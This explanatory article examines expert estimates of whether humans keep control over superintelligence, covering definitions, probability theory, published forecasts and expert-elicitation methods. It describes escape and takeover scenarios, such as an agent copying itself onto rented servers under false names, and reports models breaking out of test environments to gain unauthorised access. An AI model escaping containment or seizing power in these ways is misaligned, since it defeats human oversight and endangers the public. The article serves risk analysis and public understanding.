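# Expert estimates of the probability that humans keep control over superintelligence

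## What is being estimated, and what a probability means here

Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at almost every intellectual task, including science, programming, strategy and persuasion. Several companies are trying to build it. AI safety researchers have long asked how likely humans are to stay in control of such a system, and journalists and legislators now ask too. Answers range from near zero to near certainty and are usually given as percentages. For example, a researcher might put the chance of keeping control at 30 to 35 percent. Many surveys ask instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, which could still be much less capable than superintelligence.

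### Keeping control and losing it

Humans keep control if they can still correct, stop or replace AI systems and decide the major questions about humanity's future. They don't need to understand everything the systems do. Suppose a superintelligent system plans a country's electricity supply better than any engineer could. Humans still have control if parliament can reject a plan that would flood an inhabited valley, and if the operators can switch the system off, alter it and restart it without it obstructing them.

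The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and pay the rent by writing software under false names. Governments would still govern and people would still vote, but police would find only some of the copies, so nobody could get rid of the agent.

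An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems seize decisive power. In one scenario, the systems that run several armies' communications lock the commanders out on the same night and hold that power from then on. Most people survive and continue to go to work.

Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose their say over the future, whether or not they die. An AI takeover would cause this, but so could a long series of ordinary decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Kulveit and colleagues on a gradual form, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from what people want because the incentives favour relying on AI. Suppose that over thirty years firms, ministries and courts hand their decisions to AI because those that hold back fall behind. No system attacks anyone and elections continue, but the winners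 can change little, because no human understands the budget and switching the systems off would stop the food supply.

Extinction is the death of everyone. It could follow a takeover, if the AI systems in charge replaced farmland with power stations and let people starve. It could also happen while humans kept control, if a small group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly divides experts' fears into humans weaponising powerful AI and humans losing control of it.

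These outcomes overlap, so their probabilities only partly constrain one another. Every takeover is a loss of control, so takeover can't be more likely than loss of control. Extinction has no such relation to loss of control. A person may think that humans will probably lose control and probably survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for this, with futures that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

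Writers also define "loss of control" differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both passive loss of control, in which people gradually cede control, and active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them. The international report confines its main discussion to the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only active cases that no human intended and that involve power-seeking by the AI. A forecaster who uses the Singapore definition should give a higher probability of losing control than one who uses the narrowest definition, even if they agree about everything that will happen.

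Loss of control can also be a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats it as varying in severity and duration, and points out that a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is technically out of control. Older writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. A threshold is more convenient for estimating a probability, because someone has to be able to say afterwards whether the event occurred. But two careful people can set the threshold in different places.

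Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They note that it depends on who is meant and at what level. A government, for example, might keep control while most of its citizens lose theirs. On their account, humanity could also stay in control of what it cares about without directly controlling any AI. If a benevolent superintelligence reliably gave people what they chose but nobody could switch it off, Chin and colleagues could say that humans had kept control. The definition used here would count this as a loss of control, because it requires that humans can correct, stop or replace the system.

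### Why anyone expects trouble, and why others do not

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry that humans could lose control of machines in the early decades of computing. In its current form, the worry is that developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, so a system may pursue goals they never intended. A system far more capable than its overseers could conceal those goals and resist shutdown, and competition pushes companies to deploy such systems before anyone has checked them properly.

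Some sceptics think AI will never develop the abilities it would need to escape human control. Others think it might, but expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

### A probability with no track record

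Engineers can measure how often an aircraft part fails. If an airline has logged two million flight hours on one type of fuel pump and four pumps have failed, the failure rate is two per million hours. Anyone with the logs can check this figure, and more flight hours will make it more precise. On the simplest view of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls finite frequentism, a probability is this kind of ratio, the number of times something happened divided by the number of cases in a chosen group, called the reference class.

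No such count exists for superintelligence, because nobody has built one and seen whether humans kept control. Waiting for the first one would not help much. A coin tossed once comes up heads either 100 percent of the time or 0 percent of the time, whatever its bias, and a frequency based on the first superintelligence would be just as useless. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person. By his standard, the question of whether humans keep control has no numerical answer.

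One could base the probability on how often humans have kept control in similar cases, but the result depends on which cases count as similar. In the Stanford entry's example, a man's chance of living to 80 differs according to whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Superintelligence is a new technology, and humans have kept control of most of those. It would also be a more capable agent arriving among less capable ones, and that comparison is much less reassuring. The record alone isn't enough to decide which comparison to use.

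A probability here means a degree of belief, which is traditionally measured through bets. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the twentieth century. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if humans keep control of superintelligence and nothing if they lose it. Someone who puts the probability of keeping control at one third considers about 33 cents the fair price and would buy or sell the ticket for that amount. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* describes fifty percent as a willingness to bet at 1:1 odds. Some people have no single fair price. They would buy the ticket at 30 cents, sell it at 35, and do neither in between, so they might naturally report their probability as a range of 30 to 35 percent.

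Inconsistent betting prices can also guarantee a loss. Suppose someone prices the ticket on keeping control at 35 cents and a matching ticket on losing it at 75 cents. Another bettor can sell them both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one will pay out a dollar, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a person avoids it by following the ordinary rules of probability, which here require the two prices to add up to a dollar. These rules require only consistency, so they allow someone to give 5 percent to keeping control and 95 percent to losing it, or the reverse.

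Bets are a less reliable way to define a person's probability when the event is a catastrophe. During the solar eclipse of August 11, 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when he could not have spent the money. A bet on humans losing control of superintelligence has a milder version of this problem. Money might be worth little afterwards, so a person might refuse to pay for the bet even while fully expecting the event. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

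Philosophers disagree about how much freedom this leaves. On the most permissive view, any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable. Timothy Williamson holds instead that a hypothesis has a definite probability on the present evidence, whatever anyone thinks, so everybody could be certain of something that the evidence counts strongly against. People who call each other's estimates of AI risk absurd seem to be assuming something like Williamson's view, since otherwise they would have little to argue about except whether the estimates are consistent.

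A degree of belief is still neither arbitrary nor idle. Ramsey described it as belief measured as a basis for action, and people act on such beliefs whenever they take a job or go to war. But the evidence behind it differs in kind from the evidence about the pump. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about the stakes but misleading about the evidence, because passengers would assume that Boeing had tested something and counted the failures. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

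### From p(doom) to September 2026

People informally call such numbers p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often without defining "catastrophe". The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. For years it remained slang on that forum and among some AI researchers.

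The term "p(doom)" spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In March of that year, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). By July, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) was explaining to Australians why AI experts kept asking one another "What's your p(doom)?" It described "doom" as including both AI that turns on humanity of its own accord and AI that people deploy against others, so the term already covered both loss of control and misuse.

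Some people who take the danger seriously object to the term "p(doom)". Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several things it can refer to, including death from AI within 5 to 10 years, death within 80 to 200 years, and death shortly after superintelligence, assuming someone builds it. These could have very different probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, also dislikes the term's use. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he suggested that people would learn more by asking each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

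Expert estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. PBS recounted that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on the early stages of model training at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve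 alignment for superintelligence".

Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views in two days, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared that with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Critics accused the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

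Lichtenberg's explanation is partly that anger over data centres had prepared the public, and partly what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as with a false one, so the size of the audience is no reason to raise or lower an estimate.

Much of the coverage also conflated different claims. Hubinger's figure was for extinction within ten years. TechSpot reported that he thinks the risk from current models is low and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. In the same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that he expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could die if that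 happened. He was predicting a loss of control, with deaths as a possible consequence, and his prediction was conditional and gave no date.

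## Reading a 30 to 35 percent chance of keeping control

Unlike Christiano, someone who says only that there is "a 30 to 35 percent chance of keeping control of superintelligence" leaves out the condition as well as the date. The figure is hypothetical, but people often state their estimates this briefly. To compare it with another estimate, a reader has to know which outcome the forecaster meant, by when, whether the forecaster assumed that somebody builds superintelligence, and what they expected companies and governments to do in the meantime.

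### Outcome, date and assumptions

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online collection of AI scenarios and published estimates, sorts the estimates by outcome because they cover at least four different ones. Some people estimated the chance that AI kills everyone. Others estimated the chance that it ends or permanently subjugates humanity, that humans lose control of it, or just that things go very badly.

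One person's numbers can differ in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put the chance of AI taking control away from humans at 10 to 20 percent, which he called a wild guess, according to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. Both numbers could appear in a list as Hinton's p(doom), and a reader might mistake the second for a slightly lower estimate of the same risk.

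In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids this confusion by defining "x-risk" as only extinction by AI before he discusses any number. He mentions that in some circles a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position. Someone who holds that view and someone who gives humans a 30 percent chance of keeping control would both say "30 percent", but the first person means the chance of extinction within five years, while the second means the chance of a good outcome, with no deadline.

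It is hard to say what dates an estimate covers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) adds that he is not claiming precision and that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. This timeframe is more informative than most, but it covers when people make the decisions, and the deaths could come later.

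A forecast about keeping control needs to specify when superintelligence arrives and how long control has to last afterwards. Humans who have kept control so far can still lose it later, so the probability of keeping it can't rise as the period gets longer, and it will usually fall. One person might give 60 percent for the first year after superintelligence and 30 percent for the first fifty years.

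The 30 to 35 percent is most naturally read as a conditional probability, the chance that humans keep control if somebody builds superintelligence. People use different thresholds for superintelligence. Scott Alexander sets a demanding one in *My AI Opinions*, where he requires an AI that, with its own labs and factories, could advance technology in one year by what would feel like a century. An AI could be much better than people at almost every intellectual task some time before it could do that. A forecaster who thinks the danger begins at Alexander's threshold should give a higher probability of keeping control of the earlier system.

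Forecasters also differ in what they assume people will do. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". They also think an aggressive enough policy response could prevent it. They are forecasting what happens if nobody changes course, so they would not be wrong if governments followed their advice and humanity survived.

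Other forecasters average over what governments might do, which can hide large differences between scenarios. For example, a forecaster might give humans a 20 percent chance of keeping control if the race continues and 60 percent if a treaty slows it down, and put the chance of a treaty at 30 percent. The overall figure is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32. This forecaster would report "30 to 35 percent", although they don't think the chance is close to that in either scenario. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving said that an agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, could be enough to slow development. If he is right, an averaged figure depends heavily on a guess about what a few people will do.

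### From keeping control to losing it

If the figure is conditional on superintelligence, a 30 to 35 percent chance that humans keep control implies a 65 to 70 percent chance that they lose it.

The second step is to multiply the chance of losing control if superintelligence is built, 65 to 70 percent, by the chance that it is built. If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a given date, the overall chance of losing control to it is between 0.5 × 0.65 and 0.5 × 0.70, or 32.5 to 35 percent. The forecaster could then truthfully say "about a third" for both the chance that humans keep control if superintelligence is built and the chance that they lose control to a superintelligence that arrives by that date. An interviewer who wrote down only "about a third" could not tell later which one the forecaster meant.

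The chance of arrival makes a large difference:

| Chance that superintelligence arrives by the date | Overall chance of losing control to it | Chance that it arrives and humans keep control |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.3–17.5% | 7.5–8.8% |
| 50% | 32.5–35% | 15–17.5% |
| 75% | 48.8–52.5% | 22.5–26.3% |
| 100% | 65–70% | 30–35% |

In each row, the remaining probability is that superintelligence does not arrive by the date. In those futures nobody has lost control of a superintelligence by then, but they may still be unsafe, since people could lose control of weaker systems or use them to do enormous harm. The middle column also includes cases in which superintelligence arrives before the date and humans lose control some years after that date.

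The table keeps the conditional figure fixed, but a forecaster may change it depending on when superintelligence arrives. Many people who worry about AI think a later arrival would leave more time to work out how to align it. One participant in an online discussion of extinction risk guessed there was an 80 percent chance of extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything resembling current techniques, but saw a good argument for less than 25 percent if it is 30 years away. He later said he hadn't had an exact period in mind for the lower figure. For someone with views like his, changing the date affects both the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance of extinction if it does.

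### Losing control and dying

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. Unlike the example of a 30 to 35 percent chance of keeping control, his estimate is for the opposite outcome, has a time limit and doesn't assume that superintelligence arrives.

Converting the 35 percent to the conditional form means dividing it by the chance that superintelligence arrives in those ten years. If that chance is 50 percent, the chance of takeover given superintelligence is 0.35 / 0.5, or 70 percent, which leaves a 30 percent chance of avoiding one. If it is 90 percent, the chance of takeover is about 39 percent, which leaves 61 percent. So Shlegeris could be about as pessimistic as the forecaster in the example or much more hopeful. This calculation assumes that a superintelligence carries out every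 takeover, and it counts only takeovers, though humans could lose control in other ways. In the same exchange, another participant asked him how long he expected the step from weak AGI to superintelligence to take. He declined to answer that question because he worried that the answer might depend on finicky details of its definitions.

Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt guesses that about 50 percent of the people now alive would die, in expectation, and that literal human extinction is about 25 percent likely. The 50 percent is an average over the possible outcomes. If extinction kills everyone now alive in a quarter of takeovers, it accounts for 25 of the 50 percentage points. To account for the rest, an average of one person in three would have to die in the other takeovers, though the toll in any one of them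 could range from almost nobody to nearly everyone.

Multiplying 0.35 by 0.25 gives a chance of about 9 percent that AI takes over within ten years and humanity dies out as a result. The calculation combines two people's numbers, and Shlegeris only mostly agreed with the 0.25. The ten-year limit applies only to the takeover, and Greenblatt counts any extinction it causes within the following 300 years. He excludes cases where people consent to having their minds uploaded to computers, or where humanity makes an informed choice to die out or to turn itself into something very different.

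Shlegeris and Hubinger may be quite close on the risk of extinction, though Shlegeris might seem much more frightened to someone comparing his 35 percent with Hubinger's extinction figure of more than 10 percent. Small changes in wording also matter. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* can be read as giving the probability that AI will be able to kill everyone, which should be higher than the probability that it does so, because an AI might have the ability and never use it.

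In the running example, a 65 to 70 percent chance of losing control would mean a 16 to 17.5 percent chance of extinction by that route, if Greenblatt's 25 percent applied to every loss of control. This estimate is probably too high, because in some losses of control no AI seizes power. Someone who thinks humans will probably lose control of superintelligence can therefore still put the chance that humanity survives above 80 percent, setting aside other causes of extinction. That may be little comfort to them, because Greenblatt's figures also include a great many deaths short of extinction.

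### What people mean by disempowerment

Surveys often combine extinction with disempowerment in one question. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading people in existential risk work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of the 59 published answers was 25 percent. The question specifies both an outcome and a date, but the comments show that respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways.

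One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were no longer around. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. This excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values, even if AIs made the decisions. A third put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth found "disempowerment" hard to define and asked how much control most people have today over what they do with their time.

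The first two readings are about whether human values survive, not whether humans keep control. If people knowingly and irreversibly handed the world to AIs that shared their values, humans would have lost control, but the second respondent would not count this as disempowerment.

This alone can produce a large gap between the answers of people who agree about the future. Suppose two respondents both give 20 percent to a world that AIs run according to human values, 15 percent to one that AIs run with little regard for them, and 5 percent to extinction. The first counts every world that AIs run as disempowerment, so she answers 40 percent. The second counts only the loss of human values, so he answers 20 percent. Anyone comparing the answers would think she was twice as worried, and might look for a disagreement about alignment or timing that doesn't exist.

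For the same reason, subtracting the survey's 25 percent from 100 does not give the chance of keeping control. Some of the remaining 75 percent may be for futures in which AIs make every important decision and the respondent approves, and some is certainly for futures in which nobody builds superintelligence before 2100.

### Converting to a yearly risk

Regulators often state the risks of dams and reactors per year, so writers sometimes convert AI forecasts to the same form. Let p be the chance of losing control in any one year, and assume it is the same every year. To keep control for n years, humans have to get through each year in turn, and the chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the chance of losing control at some point during the n years, then

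1 − P = (1 − p)^n

which rearranges to p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Shlegeris's 35 percent risk of takeover over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 4.2 percent, because the tenth root of 0.65 is about 0.958. Dividing 35 by ten gives 3.5 percent, which is too low because each year's risk applies only to futures in which no takeover has happened yet.

Globaia uses the formula with n = 75 to convert forecasts for 2100. AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by then, which comes to about 1 in 2,500 a year. Globaia compares this with 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk people tolerate for one existing dam. The comparison is useful for someone who thinks 3 percent sounds small. Globaia does not convert the 10 percent figure from a large survey of AI researchers, because the survey question didn't specify a date.

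The 30 to 35 percent estimate also doesn't specify a period. Anyone converting it to a yearly risk has to assume one, and that assumption largely determines the result. The yearly risk of losing control is 10 to 11 percent if the estimate covers the ten years after superintelligence arrives, but about 1.5 percent if it covers 75 years.

Even when an estimate specifies a period, assuming an equal risk every year describes loss of control poorly. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that make sense per year, such as an asteroid strike, from those better stated per event or per invention. The chance of an asteroid strike is about the same next year as this year, and a year without one barely changes it. The risk of losing control depends on an invention, and is zero until somebody builds superintelligence.

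After that the risk may be concentrated in a short time. Irving told Reed in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but said it could take 10 to 20. He also expects a "phase shift" as systems go from human level to well beyond it, and all the evidence about how AI behaves comes from before that point. If he is right, much of the danger comes at the transition, whenever it happens. A forecaster might be sure that superintelligence will arrive at the start of year eight, and give a 65 percent chance of losing control in the three years after that. Spread evenly over ten years, this becomes 10 percent a year, and the formula then gives a 52 percent chance that humans have lost control by the end of year seven, while the forecaster's own estimate for that date is zero.

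A constant rate also leaves out what people would learn by surviving. Suppose there is an even chance that the companies' alignment methods work on superintelligence. If they work, humans never lose control, and if they fail, humans have a 50 percent chance of losing control each year. The risk in the first year is 25 percent. Getting through that year is some evidence that the methods work, so the risk falls to about 17 percent in the second year and 10 percent in the third. Over ten years the total risk is just under 50 percent, compared with 94 percent if the risk stayed at 25 percent a year.

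The risk could instead rise over time, as it might if humans lose control gradually. A forecaster can allow for any of these patterns by giving each year its own risk, so that 1 − P = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). That requires an estimate for every year, and most published estimates cover only one period. Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's estimate for a single year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If the risk stayed at 10 percent a year for ten years, the chance of avoiding a takeover would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. This matches the running example only by coincidence, and Christiano could expect the risk to be much higher or lower in the other nine years.

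## Asking experts for a probability and combining their answers

Irving and Shlegeris each reached their estimate in their own way, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two such estimates comes from the method. Risk analysts who need a probability for something they cannot measure often use structured expert elicitation, in which they ask several experts the same question under fixed rules and then combine the answers. Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five sets of these rules, called protocols, for healthcare decisions in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*.

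Suppose an organiser wants to use one to find the chance that humans keep control for the first 20 years after somebody builds superintelligence.

### From choosing experts to a second answer

It isn't obvious who counts as an expert, since nobody has worked with a superintelligence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about quantifying AI risk, says that good estimates need people who know both a particular field of risk and AI development, and that such people are very rare. Participants saw superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, as a partial substitute, but doubted whether forecasting skill carries over to new and highly technical questions.

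Some participants also wanted to test language models in the role of experts, an approach that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines. For loss of control, this would mean asking an AI system how likely AI systems are to escape control. The workshop report notes that this is circular and warns that more capable models may give systematically biased answers.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that the usual advice is to recruit four to ten people. One outlier can swing the result in a group of fewer than five, and beyond about 12 each extra person adds very little. They recommend choosing people who differ in knowledge, age and experience. Neither credentials nor recommendations from colleagues predict how well someone judges uncertain facts.

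A varied group is hard to assemble on this subject, because people who see no danger seldom make a career of studying it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. They let some experts nominate themselves, and acknowledge that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Of the 826 people they invited from their own list or at a colleague's suggestion, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. An organiser could ask those who decline for a single number, to check roughly whether they differ from those who take part.

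The organiser then words the question, which might be "Suppose a developer builds an AI system much better than humans at almost every intellectual task. What is the probability that humans can still correct, stop or replace AI systems 20 years later?" AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has found that rewording a question can change the answers a good deal, so it helps to test the question on a few people first. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using a draft scale of harm, then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so the scale had no category for a loss of $50 billion.

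Each expert then answers alone and writes down their reasons. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then their best estimate, because people who begin with a best estimate tend to set too narrow a range around it. For something measurable, such as next year's wheat harvest, experts also state, as a fourth step, how sure they are that the range contains the true value. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this four-step format to reduce overconfidence.

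The fourth question makes little sense for a single event, because nobody will discover afterwards that the true probability was 28 percent. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for the lowest and highest figures, because this makes people think about why their best estimate could be wrong. When asked for the highest plausible figure, an expert about to say 30 percent might consider that alignment could turn out to be easy and settle on 40 instead. This benefit is plausible, but they say researchers have not tested it enough. They would use only the best estimate in later calculations.

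After that, the experts see each other's answers and reasons without names, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, they usually do this in writing over several rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Before each new round they sent everyone the anonymous comments and charts of the answers, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

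In the IDEA protocol, a facilitator leads a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. In Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, experts receive feedback on the first round before the discussion starts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used the protocol with cybersecurity experts, who estimated how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware with a language model's help. According to that paper, the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous words, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, and the group need not agree. On the control question, two experts who said 20 and 80 percent might find that only one of them counts a world run by benevolent AI as a success.

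The experts then answer again in private. According to Hanea and colleagues, data from several IDEA studies suggest that people stay close to their first estimates and change them only when they hear a good reason. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save time, which may have made it even easier to keep them unchanged.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Delphi and IDEA studies often give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the true value should fall between the low and high figures about nine times in ten. Experts who achieve this with narrow ranges get the most weight, and those whose ranges often miss the true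 value get little or none. The experts do not discuss their answers.

Suppose one expert's ranges contain the true answer for 18 of 20 test questions and another's for only 9, and the experts receive weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the first puts the chance that humans keep control at 20 percent and the second puts it at 70 percent, the combined estimate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25 percent. Equal weights would give 45 percent.

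Hanea and colleagues report that weighting experts by their performance on test questions usually beats weighting them equally, citing an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies. But the test questions have to resemble the real question. An organiser could ask about next year's benchmark scores or the number of AI incidents that companies will report, but someone might predict both very well and still have no insight into superintelligence.

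Testing experts' forecasting accuracy would also take too many questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that around 100 are needed to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Hanea and colleagues mention 20 questions a day as a reasonable load, so each expert would spend a working week on tests before reaching the question about control.

Cooke's model therefore can't supply trustworthy weights for the final probability. An analyst could still use it for parts of the problem that resolve soon, such as how quickly models improve at long tasks. Delphi and IDEA can both work because neither needs a question with a known answer. IDEA seems better for a small group, since people talking to each other will soon notice that they mean different things by "control". With hundreds of experts, only written rounds are practical.

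The evidence that these procedures improve accuracy comes from estimates of events that were later observed. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 participants in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, which the researchers then compared with what happened. Nobody can yet make that comparison for superintelligence. The procedures also don't always produce agreement. After three rounds, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study still differed sharply over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" this disagreement.

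### Distortions and how to check for them

People who see a number before they answer tend to give an answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A question that mentioned the 30 to 35 percent figure would draw answers towards it. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of future safety policies short partly because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored people. An organiser can measure the effect by showing half the experts a low example and half a high one, then comparing their answers.

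Recent events can have a similar effect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may overestimate a risk because people talk about it a lot or because of a recent, high-profile failure. A panel that met in the week of Coxon's resignation might have given higher numbers than the same panel in June. Asking the panel again a few months later would show how much of the increase lasted.

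Overconfidence is hard to detect on the control question, but test questions with known answers can reveal it. If an expert's 90 percent ranges contain the truth only half the time, their range for the probability of keeping control is probably too narrow. An organiser can also ask people with extreme answers what those answers imply. Someone who gives a 99 percent chance of losing control expects to be wrong only once in a hundred judgements of that kind.

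Many people prefer round numbers, and some say 50 percent when they have no idea. To get past this, an organiser can ask the expert to compare the chance that humans keep control with the chance of drawing a red ball at random from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red. If the expert thinks the red ball is more likely, their probability that humans keep control is below 30 percent, and the organiser can reduce the number of red balls until the expert can't choose. For very small probabilities, it helps to ask for "one in how many", because someone who ticked 1 percent may have meant one in 10,000.

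The answer format can also distort estimates. Among the biases that affect experts, the blog Healthcare Economist lists the range-frequency compromise, a tendency to spread answers over whatever categories a question offers. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each of 24 risks. Even in a scenario with sensible precautions, experts on average gave catastrophe at least 5 percent for every risk. Part of that may come from the tendency to put some points in every category. Asking some experts about catastrophe alone would help show how much.

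Some people give probabilities that contradict their own other answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, excluded 72 of the 1,479 people in an online experiment because they gave logically impossible forecasts on at least two questions. An example of an impossible forecast is a 25 percent chance that a count stays below 1,000 but only a 5 percent chance that it stays below 2,000.

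An organiser can check for consistency by asking for the chance that humans keep control and, several questions later, the chance that they lose it. If both questions assume that superintelligence exists, the two answers should add up to 100 percent. Answers of 35 and 75 percent are inconsistent because they add up to 110. The organiser could scale both down to fit, but it is better to ask again, because the person may have counted partial control under both headings.

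The organiser can compare other pairs of answers in the same way, such as the chances of losing control within 10 years and within 20. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separately for the total risk and the risk from each cause, so a reader can compare the total with its parts.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

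Experts may also misstate their beliefs on purpose. An employee of an AI company might give a low risk to avoid embarrassing the company, and a campaigner might give a high risk to alarm people. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known, which gives experts a reason to report what they believe.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who states a 0.325 chance that humans keep control scores 0.675², or 0.456, if humans keep it and 0.325², or 0.106, if they lose it. If that person believes the probability they stated, they expect a score of 0.325 × 0.456 + 0.675 × 0.106 = 0.219.

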